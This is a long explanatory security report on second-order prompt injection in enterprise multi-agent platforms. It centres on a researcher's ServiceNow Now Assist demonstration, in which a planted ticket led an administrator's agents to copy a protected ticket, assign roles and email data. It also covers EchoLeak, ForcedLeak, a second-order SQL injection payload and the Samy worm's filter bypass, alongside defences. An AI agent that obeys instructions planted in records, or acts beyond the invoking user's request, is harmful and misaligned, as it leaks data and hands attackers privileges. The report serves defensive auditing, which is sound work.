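# Second-order prompt injection between enterprise AI agents: how it works and how to secure against it

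## What it means for one agent to be turned against another

Second-order prompt injection is an attack on business software whose AI agents can call on one another. An outsider writes instructions into an ordinary record, such as a help-desk ticket or a comment on a sales lead. Later, an agent reads that record while doing a job for an employee and treats the instructions as part of the job. It then passes work the employee never requested to another agent that can change records, assign roles or send email. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had made the attack work through default settings in Now Assist, the AI layer of ServiceNow's help-desk platform.

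### A help desk with two agents

An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a language model that has tools and chooses which of them to use to finish a task. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a ticket, updating a record or sending an email. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describe an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent, so their definition would exclude a script that runs each new ticket through a language model once and files the answer.

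Suppose an employee has reported to the help desk that the office VPN, the encrypted link to the company network, drops every afternoon. An administrator asks the assistant to categorise the new tickets. The triage agent that handles the request has one tool, which reads tickets. Its model receives the request and a description of the tool, and produces a structured call containing the tool's name and a ticket number. The software around the model, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, executes the call and adds the ticket's text to the model's input. The model then categorises the ticket as "network".

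The triage agent has no tool for writing "network" into the record, so an orchestrator hands that step to a records agent. An orchestrator is the agent or component that splits up a task and assigns each part. The records agent can create and update records, including those that list which employees belong to which groups. The triage agent and the records agent are both worker agents, meaning each does part of the task. In some products, a designer fixes these handovers in advance. Others have agent discovery, which lets a running task find and use agents that nobody placed in its workflow.

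Reads are sensitive as well as the final write. On the help desk, the read brings a stranger's text into the model's input. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, counts reads as tool invocations, which it defines as any requests from a model that make an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or act on information.

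### Why a ticket can work as a command

Suppose the VPN ticket runs to two more sentences. They state that the ticket needs one step before anyone can categorise it, namely adding the reporter's account to the payroll administrators' group, and that an agent without the means to do this should look for one that has them. This is indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. (In direct injection the attacker types to the model himself.)

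The weakness arises because the product's standing instructions, the administrator's request and the ticket's description all reach the model as one sequence, and the model computes its next output from the whole of it. Vendors mark which part is which and train their models to weight the parts differently, but this produces only a learned tendency, and nothing in the software prevents the model from acting on a sentence from the wrong part. The usual fix for SQL injection is to pass a customer's text as a parameter that the database never executes, but language models have no equivalent. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits treats the inability to tell data from instructions as a fundamental limitation of these models, and Christian Schneider's *AI agents as attack pivots* likewise traces the problem to trusted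 instructions and hostile content sharing one channel.

Training and filters stop many injection attempts, but they only reduce the chance that each one succeeds. An attacker who can file tickets can try more than once.

The simplest form of the attack needs only one agent, which both reads the hostile text and has the tool that does the damage. The slide deck *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends an organisation an email that asks for a reply containing the full conversation and earlier attachments. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it goes from summarising to sending that material.

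Second-order prompt injection adds a handover between agents. One agent reads text planted earlier in a system of record, and another carries out the instructions in it. In the help desk example, the triage agent cannot change group membership, so on its own it could do little worse than file the ticket in the wrong category or write a misleading summary. But the orchestrator can find the records agent, so the request reaches that agent and now looks like a step in the administrator's task. Unless the platform keeps provenance, the record of who originally wrote a piece of text, the records agent cannot tell that the step came from a ticket.

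The delay matters to an investigator because the attacker may have filed the ticket days earlier and never spoke to an agent. A log that records only the invoking user, the person whose request started the agent, will wrongly point to the administrator. As a rule of thumb, Costello writes for AppOmni, an agent is particularly susceptible if its task involves reading a field that someone other than the invoking user filled in.

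Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate maps of such a system, one showing who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other showing where content came from and where it can flow. A ticket system belongs on both, because agents need permission to act on it and strangers can put text into it. At each tool call, the platform has to use both maps to establish whether the user may take the action and whether the text that prompted the call came from a source entitled to request it.

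### Three meanings of "privilege"

Accounts of these attacks often describe a low-privilege agent that recruits a high-privilege one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, summarises the ServiceNow case in roughly those words. The phrase is loose enough to mislead an auditor, because "privilege" can refer to any of these:

- the rights of the person who planted the text, who on the help desk can create tickets and perhaps nothing else;
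- the rights of the invoking user, here an administrator who can read and change almost everything;
- the tools each agent has, and any credentials of its own, such as a service account (an account that belongs to a piece of software) or a stored access token.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, similarly distinguish an agent's own configuration (its standing instructions, tools and assigned credentials) from the authority that a person or organisation delegates to it.

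An agent can perform only the operations its tools offer, and only on the records its identity may access. A triage agent with no update tool cannot change a record even when an administrator starts it, and a records agent with an update tool cannot change a record that the account it runs under may not open. A second agent can therefore contribute operations or record access that the first agent lacks.

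| Gain from the second agent | First agent | Second agent | What the planted text can now reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Reads tickets with the administrator's rights | Updates records with the same administrator's rights | A new operation, on records the administrator could already change |
| Identity | Updates records with an ordinary employee's rights | Updates records through a service account that covers every department | The same operation, on records the employee could not touch |
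| Both | Reads tickets with an ordinary employee's rights | Assigns roles through an administrative service account | A new operation and wider rights |

The ServiceNow demonstration belongs in the top row. Costello explains that Now Assist agents run by default with the rights of the user who started the interaction, so the recruited agent added tools but no new identity. Sotiropoulos gives an example of a gain in identity, though in that case a credential passes between agents instead of a task. A coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, the code-hosting service, and the token leaks to a less privileged orchestration agent during a handover. An attacker then sends that agent a crafted request that makes a private repository public.

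The right repair depends on whether the attacker gains tools or identity. If the gain is in tools, forcing the second agent to run with the invoking user's rights changes nothing, because it already does. Keeping the two agents from reaching each other, or requiring a person to approve the update, is more useful. If the gain is in identity, the second agent's account is the first thing to fix. In every row, the planted text also lets the attacker do more than they could alone, so comparing only the two agents can understate the attacker's gain. In the top row, the agents have equal rights, but the attacker still goes from filing tickets to acting with an administrator's rights.

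### Hardy's compiler

Security engineers had a name for this pattern long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in its home directory, SYSX, so Tymshare's engineers gave it a licence to write to files in that directory.

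The billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence to write there and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that each fails. The compiler cannot refuse to write to every file in SYSX, since someone with proper access to the directory may want output there. Refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one was added. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the rights of the person who invoked it, and no way to specify which applied to a given write. This made it a confused deputy, a program that has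 legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no capability to pass to the compiler, and knowing the file's name would not have been enough.

The story matches the help desk case fairly well. The records agent corresponds to the compiler, and the ticket's description corresponds to the file name, as text that the attacker is entitled to supply. The administrator's rights, combined with the agent's update tool, correspond to the licence. The platform's permission check, like Tymshare's operating system, allows the change, because the administrator is permitted to change who is in the payroll group. Filters that search tickets for suspicious phrases resemble Hardy's failed repairs,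 since they need a new entry for every new wording.

The agent case is worse in one respect that the analogy can obscure, because planted text can change the task itself. Tymshare's customer could choose the file, but the compiler's task stayed the same, and the only possible harm was output in the wrong place. With an agent, the possible harm depends on the tools within reach, and Costello says the same of the tools held by a team of Now Assist agents. The customer also ran the compiler himself, whereas the author of a ticket only has to wait until someone with more authority starts an agent.

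*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of identity and authorisation in multi-agent systems, describes the confused deputy problem for agents this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." It lists a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task needs as a separate threat. The two often occur together but need different treatment, because reducing an agent's authority limits the damage it can do as a confused deputy without making it harder to confuse.

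### Where OWASP files the risk

In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Second-order prompt injection falls mainly under two of its categories, ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) and ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse). The vendor PointGuard AI interprets ASI03 as covering confused deputies that span several agents (*OWASP ASI03*). An attack that gains only the use of tools also fits ASI02 (Tool Misuse and Exploitation), which *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) applies when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its granted privileges. The registry lets one incident carry several codes, but an organisation that allows only one will file the same kind of attack under different categories.

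### The order of the work

Securing or auditing a platform like this usually falls to a platform administrator, a security engineer or an outside auditor. None of them needs to know how to train a model. They do need access to the platform's configuration and logs, and the authority to change how agents run. Each step of the work depends on those before it, since nobody can set an approval rule for a call between agents that nobody knew was possible:

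1. Follow one documented attack from the planted text to the result.
2. Find the fields that outsiders can write and agents later read.
3. Map which agents can call which others, including calls that no workflow lists.
4. Establish whose authority each agent uses when it acts.
5. Limit the authority that passes on at each handover, for instance with on-behalf-of tokens, which name both the user and the agent.
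6. Decide what an agent may accept from another agent.
7. Decide which actions need a person's approval and which the platform should block outright.
8. Test the whole chain of agents with planted text.
9. Monitor the agents in operation, and prepare the response to a compromise.

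## Worked example: the ServiceNow ticket that recruited a second agent

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform on which companies run help desks, HR requests and other internal services as records in tables. Costello, who then led AppOmni's research into the security of cloud business software, described his attack on ServiceNow's Now Assist (called Otto in some newer documentation) in an AppOmni post. He showed that a person who could only file tickets could get an administrator's agents to copy a protected ticket into one the attacker could open. The attack relied on the way Now Assist agents find one another and on tools that ran without human approval, not on a flaw in the code.

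### How Now Assist agents find one another

Agent discovery in Now Assist comes into play when an agent cannot finish a request alone, and the employee who made the request may notice only that the work is done. Discovery depends on three conditions, and in 2025 the default settings met all of them:

- The language model behind the agents has to support discovery. Administrators could then choose between ServiceNow's own Now LLM, which was the default, and an Azure OpenAI model. Both supported it.
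- The agents have to belong to the same team. ServiceNow groups agents into one team automatically when an administrator deploys them to the same channel, such as the standard Virtual Agent (a chat assistant) or the Now Assist Developer panel. Costello writes that users often do not realise this has happened.
- Each agent has to carry the mark "discoverable", which publication sets by default.

An administrator who publishes two agents to one chat assistant therefore connects them without choosing to. ServiceNow's documentation made this easy to miss. *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer*, updated in May 2025, and *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* both define a discoverable agent as one that runs when a user's message matches it. According to Costello, the discoverable mark also determines which agents other agents can find.

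Two background components do the finding, and he writes that most users and even platform administrators do not know they exist. The AiA ReAct Engine runs the task. It moves information between agents and hands out the pieces of work, much as a manager would. When the engine needs an agent for some piece, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. The search covers only discoverable agents in the team tied to the channel where the conversation began. (ServiceNow's Orchestrator thus has a narrower job than an orchestrator in the general sense, which here means the two components together.)

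ServiceNow's *Configuring Now Assist AI agents*, updated in June 2026, says that a language model writes a "proficiency" description for every agent from its role, its instructions and the descriptions of its tools. The Orchestrator probably uses these descriptions to choose the "most suitable" agent. If so, it compares what a task needs with what each agent can do and ignores where the task came from. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* adds that agents turn to the Orchestrator when they run into difficulty. An attacker who can give an agent a job it lacks the tools for can therefore trigger a search for another agent.

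### The two tickets

Costello deployed several agents to a conversational channel that only the administrator could use, so the attacker could not talk to any of them. Two of these agents, both supplied ready-made by ServiceNow, matter here. The Categorize ITSM incident AI agent (ITSM is IT service management, or help-desk work) could read incident tickets and summarise them from their fields. The Record Management AI agent could read, create and update records in any table that descends from the platform's general task table.

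He then created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. One ticket, INC0000001, contained text that the platform's access control lists, the rules on who may do what with a record, barred this user from reading. Logged in as this user, Costello filed a second ticket, INC0000002, and put the planted text in its description field.

The planted text instructed any agent reading the ticket to read the description of INC0000001 and write its contents into the description of INC0000002 before continuing with its original task. If the agent could not do this itself, the text allowed it to look for other agents that could.

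Writing the instruction takes no technical skill because it is in plain English. It keeps the administrator's request and presents the copying as a step towards completing it, so the ticket could still be categorised and the administrator might see nothing odd. It also permits the agent to look for other agents, which steers an agent without an update tool towards agent discovery.

From the roles Costello gives each component, the attack ran in this order:

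1. The administrator asks the assistant to deal with INC0000002, and the categorising agent starts work with the administrator's rights.
2. The agent reads the ticket, including the planted text.
3. The model treats the copying as part of the task. The agent has nothing to update a record with, so the ReAct Engine needs another agent.
4. The Orchestrator searches the team and finds the Record Management agent, which is discoverable and can update tickets.
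5. The Record Management agent, also running with the administrator's rights, writes the contents of INC0000001 into the description of INC0000002.
6. The attacker opens INC0000002, which is his own ticket, and reads them.

Both agents could read tickets, so either could have fetched INC0000001. But the theft depended on a write, which only the Record Management agent could perform. Without it, the protected text would have appeared only in the administrator's own conversation, and the administrator was entitled to see it.

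As with Hardy's compiler, every permission check passed. The rule barring the attacker from INC0000001 never applied, because the attacker's account never tried to open the ticket.

ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout the test, but it may not have been set to block attacks. The July 2025 edition of ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* describes a filter, Now Assist Guardian, that detected and logged injection attempts, with blocking the response as an additional setting. Costello does not say whether he had blocking switched on or whether the filter logged his ticket. His result shows that a customer could have the feature enabled and still lose the data, but it does not show how the filter performs with blocking on.

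### Roles and email

In other tests, more complex planted text got an agent to assign roles to the malicious user, including the administrator role. This is worse than a leaked ticket because an attacker with that role no longer needs agents. Costello does not name the agents involved, but he describes the Record Management agent as working on tickets and other tasks, so the role assignment presumably went through a different tool.

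On an instance set up to send mail, the agents could also email the contents of records to an outside address. In an interview for AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, published in early 2026, he summarized one such ticket, which asked any AI agent to drop its instructions and email over data from someone else's ticket. In the copying test he needed an account with a ticket he could reopen, but email could deliver the data to an attacker who had managed to get text into a record and could not log in.

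Given these results, an auditor can judge the potential damage better from the tools available to the whole team of agents than from the job of the agent that reads the tickets.

### How much weight the tests can bear

One researcher ran these tests on agents he had deployed himself, with tickets he had written. His post does not report a success rate, how many wordings he tried, or which of the two available models he used. Defenders need a success rate to compare against when they check whether a new setting helped.

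Costello says that, besides discovery, the attack requires the tools to run autonomously, without a person approving each call. He describes the discovery settings as defaults, but he does not specify whether the Record Management agent's update tool was autonomous by default or he had configured it that way. An administrator therefore cannot assume from his result that an unmodified instance would behave the same way.

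His employer, AppOmni, has a commercial interest in the finding. The post recommends AppOmni's product AgentGuard for detecting such attacks, and SecurityBrief US covered the research in its report on the launch of AppOmni's ServiceNow protection. ServiceNow had every reason to dispute a false claim, but it confirmed that the behaviour was intended. This supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often planted text works.

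Costello told The Hacker News that organisations which do not examine their configurations closely are "likely already at risk", but his post reports no attack on a real customer. The AI Agent Index, an MIT catalogue of agent products, classes his finding as risk research rather than an incident. Its ServiceNow entry, *AI Agents*, also records no third-party testing of the agents and no internal safety evaluation, so there was no independent measurement to compare with his finding.

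### Where the chain could have broken

The attack needed every stage to succeed, and a defender could have stopped it at several points. These points appear here in the order that the remaining steps of the work address them.

- The description field took free text from the least trusted account on the system, and an agent working for the most trusted one read it.
- The reading agent and the writing agent sat in one team. Costello recommends separate teams, each holding only the agents that a particular task needs. He adds that this does not remove the risk, since planted text can still misuse whatever tools remain in the team.
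- Both agents ran as the administrator. An identity with rights over a narrower set of tickets might have had no access to INC0000001.
- The handover passed on all of the administrator's authority, although the task was to categorise a single ticket.
- The Record Management agent accepted a job that had originated in a stranger's ticket.
- The update went through without approval. In supervised mode the administrator would have seen a request to overwrite a ticket's description, which is an odd thing for a categorisation to need. The platform could also have refused outright to copy text from a restricted record into one that more people can read.
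- Nobody had tried planted text on this combination of agents before an administrator used it. (In Costello's case the trial was the whole point, but a company would want to run one before going live.)
- The tools that ran did not fit the request. Costello suggests comparing the two, which in this case would have set a request to categorise one ticket against a read of another ticket and an update.

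Splitting the agents into separate teams protects more than requiring a person's approval, because it would have stopped the copy however the attacker phrased the ticket. Approval would have worked only if an administrator read the prompt carefully, possibly at the end of a long queue.

### ServiceNow's reply and the case for opt-in

Before publishing, Costello demonstrated the attack to ServiceNow's security team and sent them a draft of his post. According to AdExchanger, the company replied that the system was working "as designed". It revised its documentation, and it emailed customers about the risks of communication between agents, crediting Costello and AppOmni. It left the feature on by default. It did patch a separate flaw that AppOmni had found in its AI platform, CVE-2025-12420, which according to CyberScoop could have let unauthenticated people impersonate legitimate users.

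ServiceNow has a reasonable argument for agents that cooperate. Several agents that each do one narrow job well can be more dependable than a single agent that does everything, but they have to hand work to one another to be useful. ServiceNow's *Create an AI agent* adds that collaboration gives better results with fewer calls to the language model. The company's configuration guide makes a similar case for tools, advising administrators to give each one a single purpose because agents struggle to decide when a multipurpose tool applies.

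Specialisation has a security benefit because it creates boundaries between agents where a platform can put a control. Planted text works directly on a single agent that holds every tool.

Costello accepts that collaboration is useful. He told AdExchanger that the only real fix is a person in the loop, but conceded that this would undercut the automation customers are paying for. He asked only that communication between agents be off until a customer turns it on.

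He has the better argument about the default. The benefits of specialist agents justify offering discovery, but they give little reason to connect every agent that shares a channel, because a company that wants two particular agents to cooperate can already put them in a workflow. An opt-in rule would require customers who want more than that to find a setting, but customers who do not know their agents are connected have no reason to look for the setting that separates them. ServiceNow already follows the opt-in principle for outsiders. In its stock *Incident category configuration AI agent*, the setting that allows external discovery is off by default.

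### What is on by default in late 2026

ServiceNow names its releases after places. The recent ones, in order, are Yokohama, Zurich, Australia and Brazil. Customers upgrade at different times, so two companies may have different defaults on the same day.

Discovery appears not to have changed. AdExchanger found it still on by default in early 2026. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* for Zurich, which run to Patch 9, list no change to how agents are automatically grouped into teams or marked as discoverable. For the Brazil release, ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance*, updated on 10 September 2026, has headings for permissions, data protection, monitoring, governance, threats and external agents, none of which covers discovery among a customer's own agents. ServiceNow has also made cooperation between agents faster with a scheduling mode called Route, which runs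 tools in parallel when one agent needs help from another.

An administrator should therefore assume that the three conditions still hold and check the instance itself. ServiceNow's reference page for the Australia release lists two tables, Teams and Team members, that record which agents belong together. The page gives Azure OpenAI as the default model provider for agents, and Costello reported that this option supports discovery. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are now available too, and anyone who selects one should find out whether it supports discovery. The page also lists a property that governs agent discovery in Virtual Agent, whose default leaves the decision to a router. Setting it to "NEVER" limits the assistant to answering questions without agents, which is drastic but effective for that channel.

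Other defaults now enable more AI. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default*, a platform skill named "AI agents" has been on by default since 20 January 2026 for new customers, and for upgrading customers who had the software installed but had never turned the skill on or changed its roles. Neither of the two agents from Costello's test is on the document's list. An administrator still activates each agent and chooses which chat assistants can invoke it, according to ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent*.

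The larger changes concern who may start an agent and what rights it then has. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains that since Zurich Patch 1 and Yokohama Patch 6 an administrator cannot save an agent without specifying who may discover and use it. In the Australia release, new instances also refuse access to any agent that has no rule of its own, but upgraded instances keep the old behaviour until an administrator opts in, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026. None of this would have stopped Costello, because the administrator who started the agent had every right to do so. ServiceNow warns customers not to assume that these rules limit what an agent does once it is running.

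Role masking comes closer to fixing the problem. ServiceNow introduced it in December 2025, the month after the disclosure, with Zurich Patch 4 and Yokohama Patch 11. Agents still run with the invoking user's rights by default, but the administrator must now choose a subset of roles that the agent may inherit. If the Record Management agent could inherit only a help-desk role, it could not make anyone an administrator, whatever the ticket said. The copying test would probably still succeed, because INC0000001 is an incident, and ServiceNow uses a help-desk role as its example of what an agent needs to open incident records. Chen describes the masked roles as carrying over from a workflow to its agents and then to their skills. He does not mention agents recruited through discovery, so that case needs a separate test.

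The injection filter has also become stricter, though possibly not for agents. In the March 2026 edition of its guide, ServiceNow gives "block and log" at a medium severity threshold as the default for all Now Assist skills except Platform and custom skills. ServiceNow's list of default-on features puts the "AI agents" skill under Now Assist Platform. If the exception follows the same classification, the stricter default does not apply to agents until someone configures it. Guardian for agents is a separate setting, which ServiceNow's *Configure security controls* describes as protection against harmful content in messages between people and agents. Planted text arrives through a record instead, so an administrator should not assume that the setting covers it.

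ServiceNow has also added a kill switch for runaway agents, but it would not have stopped Costello's attack, which needed only one ticket. The switch detects agents that run repeatedly on the same records, and by default it counts a breach only when there are at least 25 such records. Even then, it only issues a warning unless an administrator changes the mode.

The stock agents from the test are still in the catalogue. ServiceNow's *Example AI agent*, for the Brazil release, now offers the categorising agent as a model for customers who build their own, so agents that read tickets written by other people are likely to become more common. ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent*, updated in August 2026, describes a workflow in which the Record Management agent fetches a record, displays it, and then updates or creates records if the user approves. If that approval step had worked in Costello's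 test, the administrator would have had a chance to refuse the copy. An auditor should still open the update tool and check that its execution mode is supervised, because an approval step written only into an agent's instructions depends on the model following them, and planted text is meant to make it do something else.

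## Find the fields outsiders can write and agents later read

Costello's attack used a ticket description, but a company's help desk, sales and HR systems hold thousands of other fields, and agents can read many of them. Securing the platform therefore starts with listing the fields through which an outsider's text can reach an agent. An outsider here is anyone with less authority than the person who later starts the agent, including an ordinary employee whose tickets are read by an administrator's agent.

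Web developers had to do much the same search twenty years ago, because attackers had learned to store text that looked harmless when it arrived but caused damage when another part of the site used it.

### A username that changes someone else's password

Applications send commands to a database in a language called SQL. In ordinary SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, and the application pastes it into a command and runs it at once. In the second-order version, the application stores the fragment first and runs it later as part of another command.

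Suppose a visitor registers on a site under the name `admin'--`. In SQL a single quote marks the end of a piece of text, and two hyphens make the database ignore the rest of the line. The site's developers know about the quote, so their registration code doubles it, and the database then treats it as an ordinary character:

```
insert into users (username, password) values ('admin''--', 'rosebud')
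```

The database stores the name just as the visitor typed it, and nothing else happens. A week later he asks to change his password. The application checks his old password, which is correct because the account is his own. It then fetches his username from the database and builds a new command:

```
update users set password = 'tulip' where username = 'admin'--'
```

This time the code does not double the quote, because the name came from the site's own database and the developers trusted it. The database treats the quote after "admin" as the end of the name, ignores everything after the hyphens, and sets a new password for the admin account. The visitor can now log in as the administrator.

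In web security, "second-order" refers to this delay between storing and running. In this report, second-order prompt injection also requires a second agent, so auditors will see the label used in older literature for attacks that involve only one program.

### The Samy worm

A website that shows one visitor's text to another has a related problem, called stored cross-site scripting. If the text contains a script (a small program that runs in the browser) and the site passes it on unchanged, the second visitor's browser runs it as though the site had written it. *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses* (Grossman, 2007) lists blog comments, user reviews and message boards among the places where attackers leave such scripts. If the viewer is logged in, the script can do what they can do on that site.

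On 4 October 2005, Samy Kamkar put a script in his own profile on MySpace, a social network with over 32 million users. His *Technical explanation of The MySpace Worm* describes how MySpace's filter allowed only a few HTML tags and deleted the word "javascript", which his script needed, wherever it appeared. Kamkar hid the script in a style setting and split the word across two lines. The filter missed the split word, but some browsers joined the halves and ran the script.

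When a logged-in user opened the profile, the script made their browser add Kamkar as a friend, write "but most of all, samy is my hero" on their own profile, and copy the script there, so it spread to anyone who then visited that profile. MySpace also required each request to include a random code generated on a confirmation page, but the script fetched the page, read the code and sent it back. According to Grossman, the worm altered over a million profiles overnight, and MySpace had to shut the site down to stop it.

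In each case the platform checked the planted text when it came in. The registration code doubled the quote, MySpace deleted forbidden words, and ServiceNow let Costello's test user write only where he had permission. The text got much less scrutiny when it was read later, because it then came from the platform's own records. The harm depended on the reader's rights. The password command ran with the application's rights over the whole user table, the worm used each viewer's login, and the planted ticket used the administrator's access.

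### How researchers hunted stored attacks

Testers can find ordinary injection flaws quickly because the site's next response shows the result of their test string. Ollmann explained in *Second-order Code Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NGSSoftware, that stored attacks are harder to find because the string may surface days or months later, in a different application and in front of a different person. He judged the automated scanners of the time unable to find most of these flaws. He advised testers to obtain data-flow diagrams, search the databases and logs for their strings throughout the test, and review by hand the support applications that read the same data.

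Two of his examples carry over to agents almost unchanged. Sites often did little to clean the personal details that customers typed into their own accounts, since only the customer would normally see them. When companies then gave help-desk staff web pages for viewing customer records, a script in an address field could run on a support worker's computer. The attacker could prompt this by phoning the support line and saying that his address looked wrong. Ollmann's other example is the web server's log, which records the browser type that each visitor's browser reports. A visitor can put anything in that field, and an administrator may later open a page of statistics drawn from the log.

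Dahse and Holz (2014), in *Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, replaced the waiting with an analysis of source code. Without running the application, their program looked for places where the code wrote visitors' data to a lasting store, such as a database or session data, and places where it read from one. It then matched writes and reads of the same location and flagged cases where a visitor's input could reach a security-critical operation without being cleaned. They found 159 second-order vulnerabilities in six popular web applications, including the academic conference systems HotCRP and OpenConf. They also found serious flaws that earlier studies of the same applications had missed.

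An auditor of agents can match writes to later reads, as a program analyzing a web application does, but can't rule out paths the same way. A web application's code determines where a value goes after it is read, so a path that never reaches anything sensitive is harmless. With an agent, no code connects a ticket's description to a record update, so the auditor has to assume that text in any field the agent reads can influence every tool it has.

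### Building the inventory

The inventory is a table that lists each field, who can write to it, which agent reads it, and what that agent can reach.

Starting from the agents' read tools is easiest, since a company has fewer agents than forms. For each tool, the auditor lists every field it returns, including those the agent doesn't need. A tool that fetches a whole ticket may return the reporter's display name, the email subject line and dozens of custom fields along with the description. The simplest fix at this step is for an administrator to remove the unneeded fields from the tool's output, which also removes them from the inventory.

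The next step is to list everyone who can write to each remaining field. Text can arrive by routes other than the on-screen form. Many help desks turn incoming email into tickets, partners load records through an API, and sales staff import spreadsheets of trade-fair contacts. Platform rules also copy text from one record to another, so a customer's words can end up in a field that only employees can edit. The same can happen when an agent saves a summary of a ticket, and the platform then lists the agent as the writer even though a stranger may have supplied the text. The inventory should name the earliest author, or "anyone" if the platform doesn't record where text came from.

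Ollmann's test strings help to check this work, because he wanted each one to carry a unique identifier that a tester could trace to the place and time of entry. An auditor can put a harmless phrase with its own number into each form, mailbox and import file, leave the phrases for a few weeks, then search the agents' logged inputs for the numbers. Any number that turns up in an agent's input shows a route from an outsider to that agent, even if the route is missing from the system diagrams.

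The entry for the reading agent should also record who starts it, because on many platforms the agent runs with that person's permissions. The last column should list the agent's tools, the records its identity can open, and every way its output can leave the company. Besides outgoing email, the ways out may include some that no one thinks of as tools.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

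Developers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries. The application first sends the database a command with placeholders, such as `update users set password = ? where username = ?`. The database fixes the command's structure before it receives the values, so no value can change that structure. The username `admin'--` would match only an account with exactly that name. Developers therefore don't have to recognise hostile input.

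A prompt has no such fixed structure, because instructions and ticket text reach the model as one sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that in an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'". In his view, detection, training and marking data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was, and he recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy.

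David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that better defaults made them rare after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building generative AI into most applications, and he warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if they design without prompt injection in mind.

The closest thing to a parameter is a field that cannot hold free text. If a ticket's priority can take only five values, the platform can enforce this with ordinary code, and no instruction can enter through that field, however the model behaves. Some agents could work from such fields alone. An agent that routes tickets by product and office location, for example, may not need the description. Most help-desk work does need it, so the inventory will still include free-text fields.

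For these fields, David C emphasizes ordinary code that limits what the system can do. He cites a rule from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to those of that person. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have only the tools that the company would give a stranger. Taken literally, this would stop many help-desk agents from updating records, because the person who filed the ticket often has no right to do so. The rule is still useful for ranking the inventory. A row needs attention first if a stranger can write the field and the agent can open every customer record. Planted text gains the attacker much less if the writer and the invoking user have the same rights.

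### What a filter on entry can do

Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, advises customers to use strict input validation and prompt-injection detection on all user-controlled fields. These filters are worth having because they can cap the length of a field, reject prose in a phone number field, and block attacks that reuse published wording. They can also log failed attempts, which is useful because David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an attack before it works.

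No filter can reliably decide whether a sentence is an instruction. Ollmann advised web applications to accept only characters on an approved list. This works well against code, which usually needs quotes, brackets or other special characters, but planted text can use only letters and spaces. Lists of forbidden phrases do no better, as David C warns. Kamkar got past MySpace's filter by splitting one word of code, and English gives an attacker far more freedom than a programming language with strict rules.

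Researchers found the same limit in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. A post on the Cloud Security Alliance site describes how they got an agent built there to leak data without any user clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix within two months. It did not explain the fix in detail, but the researchers' tests suggested that a classifier, a program that sorts text into safe and suspicious, now blocked their particular payload. A differently worded attack might still have worked.

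A filter on a web form also misses text that arrives by email or import, or that was in the database before the filter was installed. Ollmann recommended that each application should clean stored data when it retrieves it, since data that is safe for one application may be dangerous to another. For agents, this means scanning a record when the agent reads it. This covers every route into the field, and an administrator can make the scan stricter for an agent that can send email than for one that can only sort tickets.

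### ForcedLeak, traced through the inventory

Noma Security, which sells security for AI agents, found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building such agents, and named it ForcedLeak. Noma told Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and The Hacker News reported the flaw that September. ForcedLeak scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and affected companies that used Agentforce with the Web-to-Lead feature.

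Web-to-Lead puts a form on a company's website and saves each submission as a lead, or possible customer, in its customer relationship management (CRM) system. The ForcedLeak attack used the form's description box. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) puts the box's limit at about 42,000 characters, far more than an attacker needs, since a few plain sentences were enough for Costello. Anyone who could open the web page could submit the form. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example.

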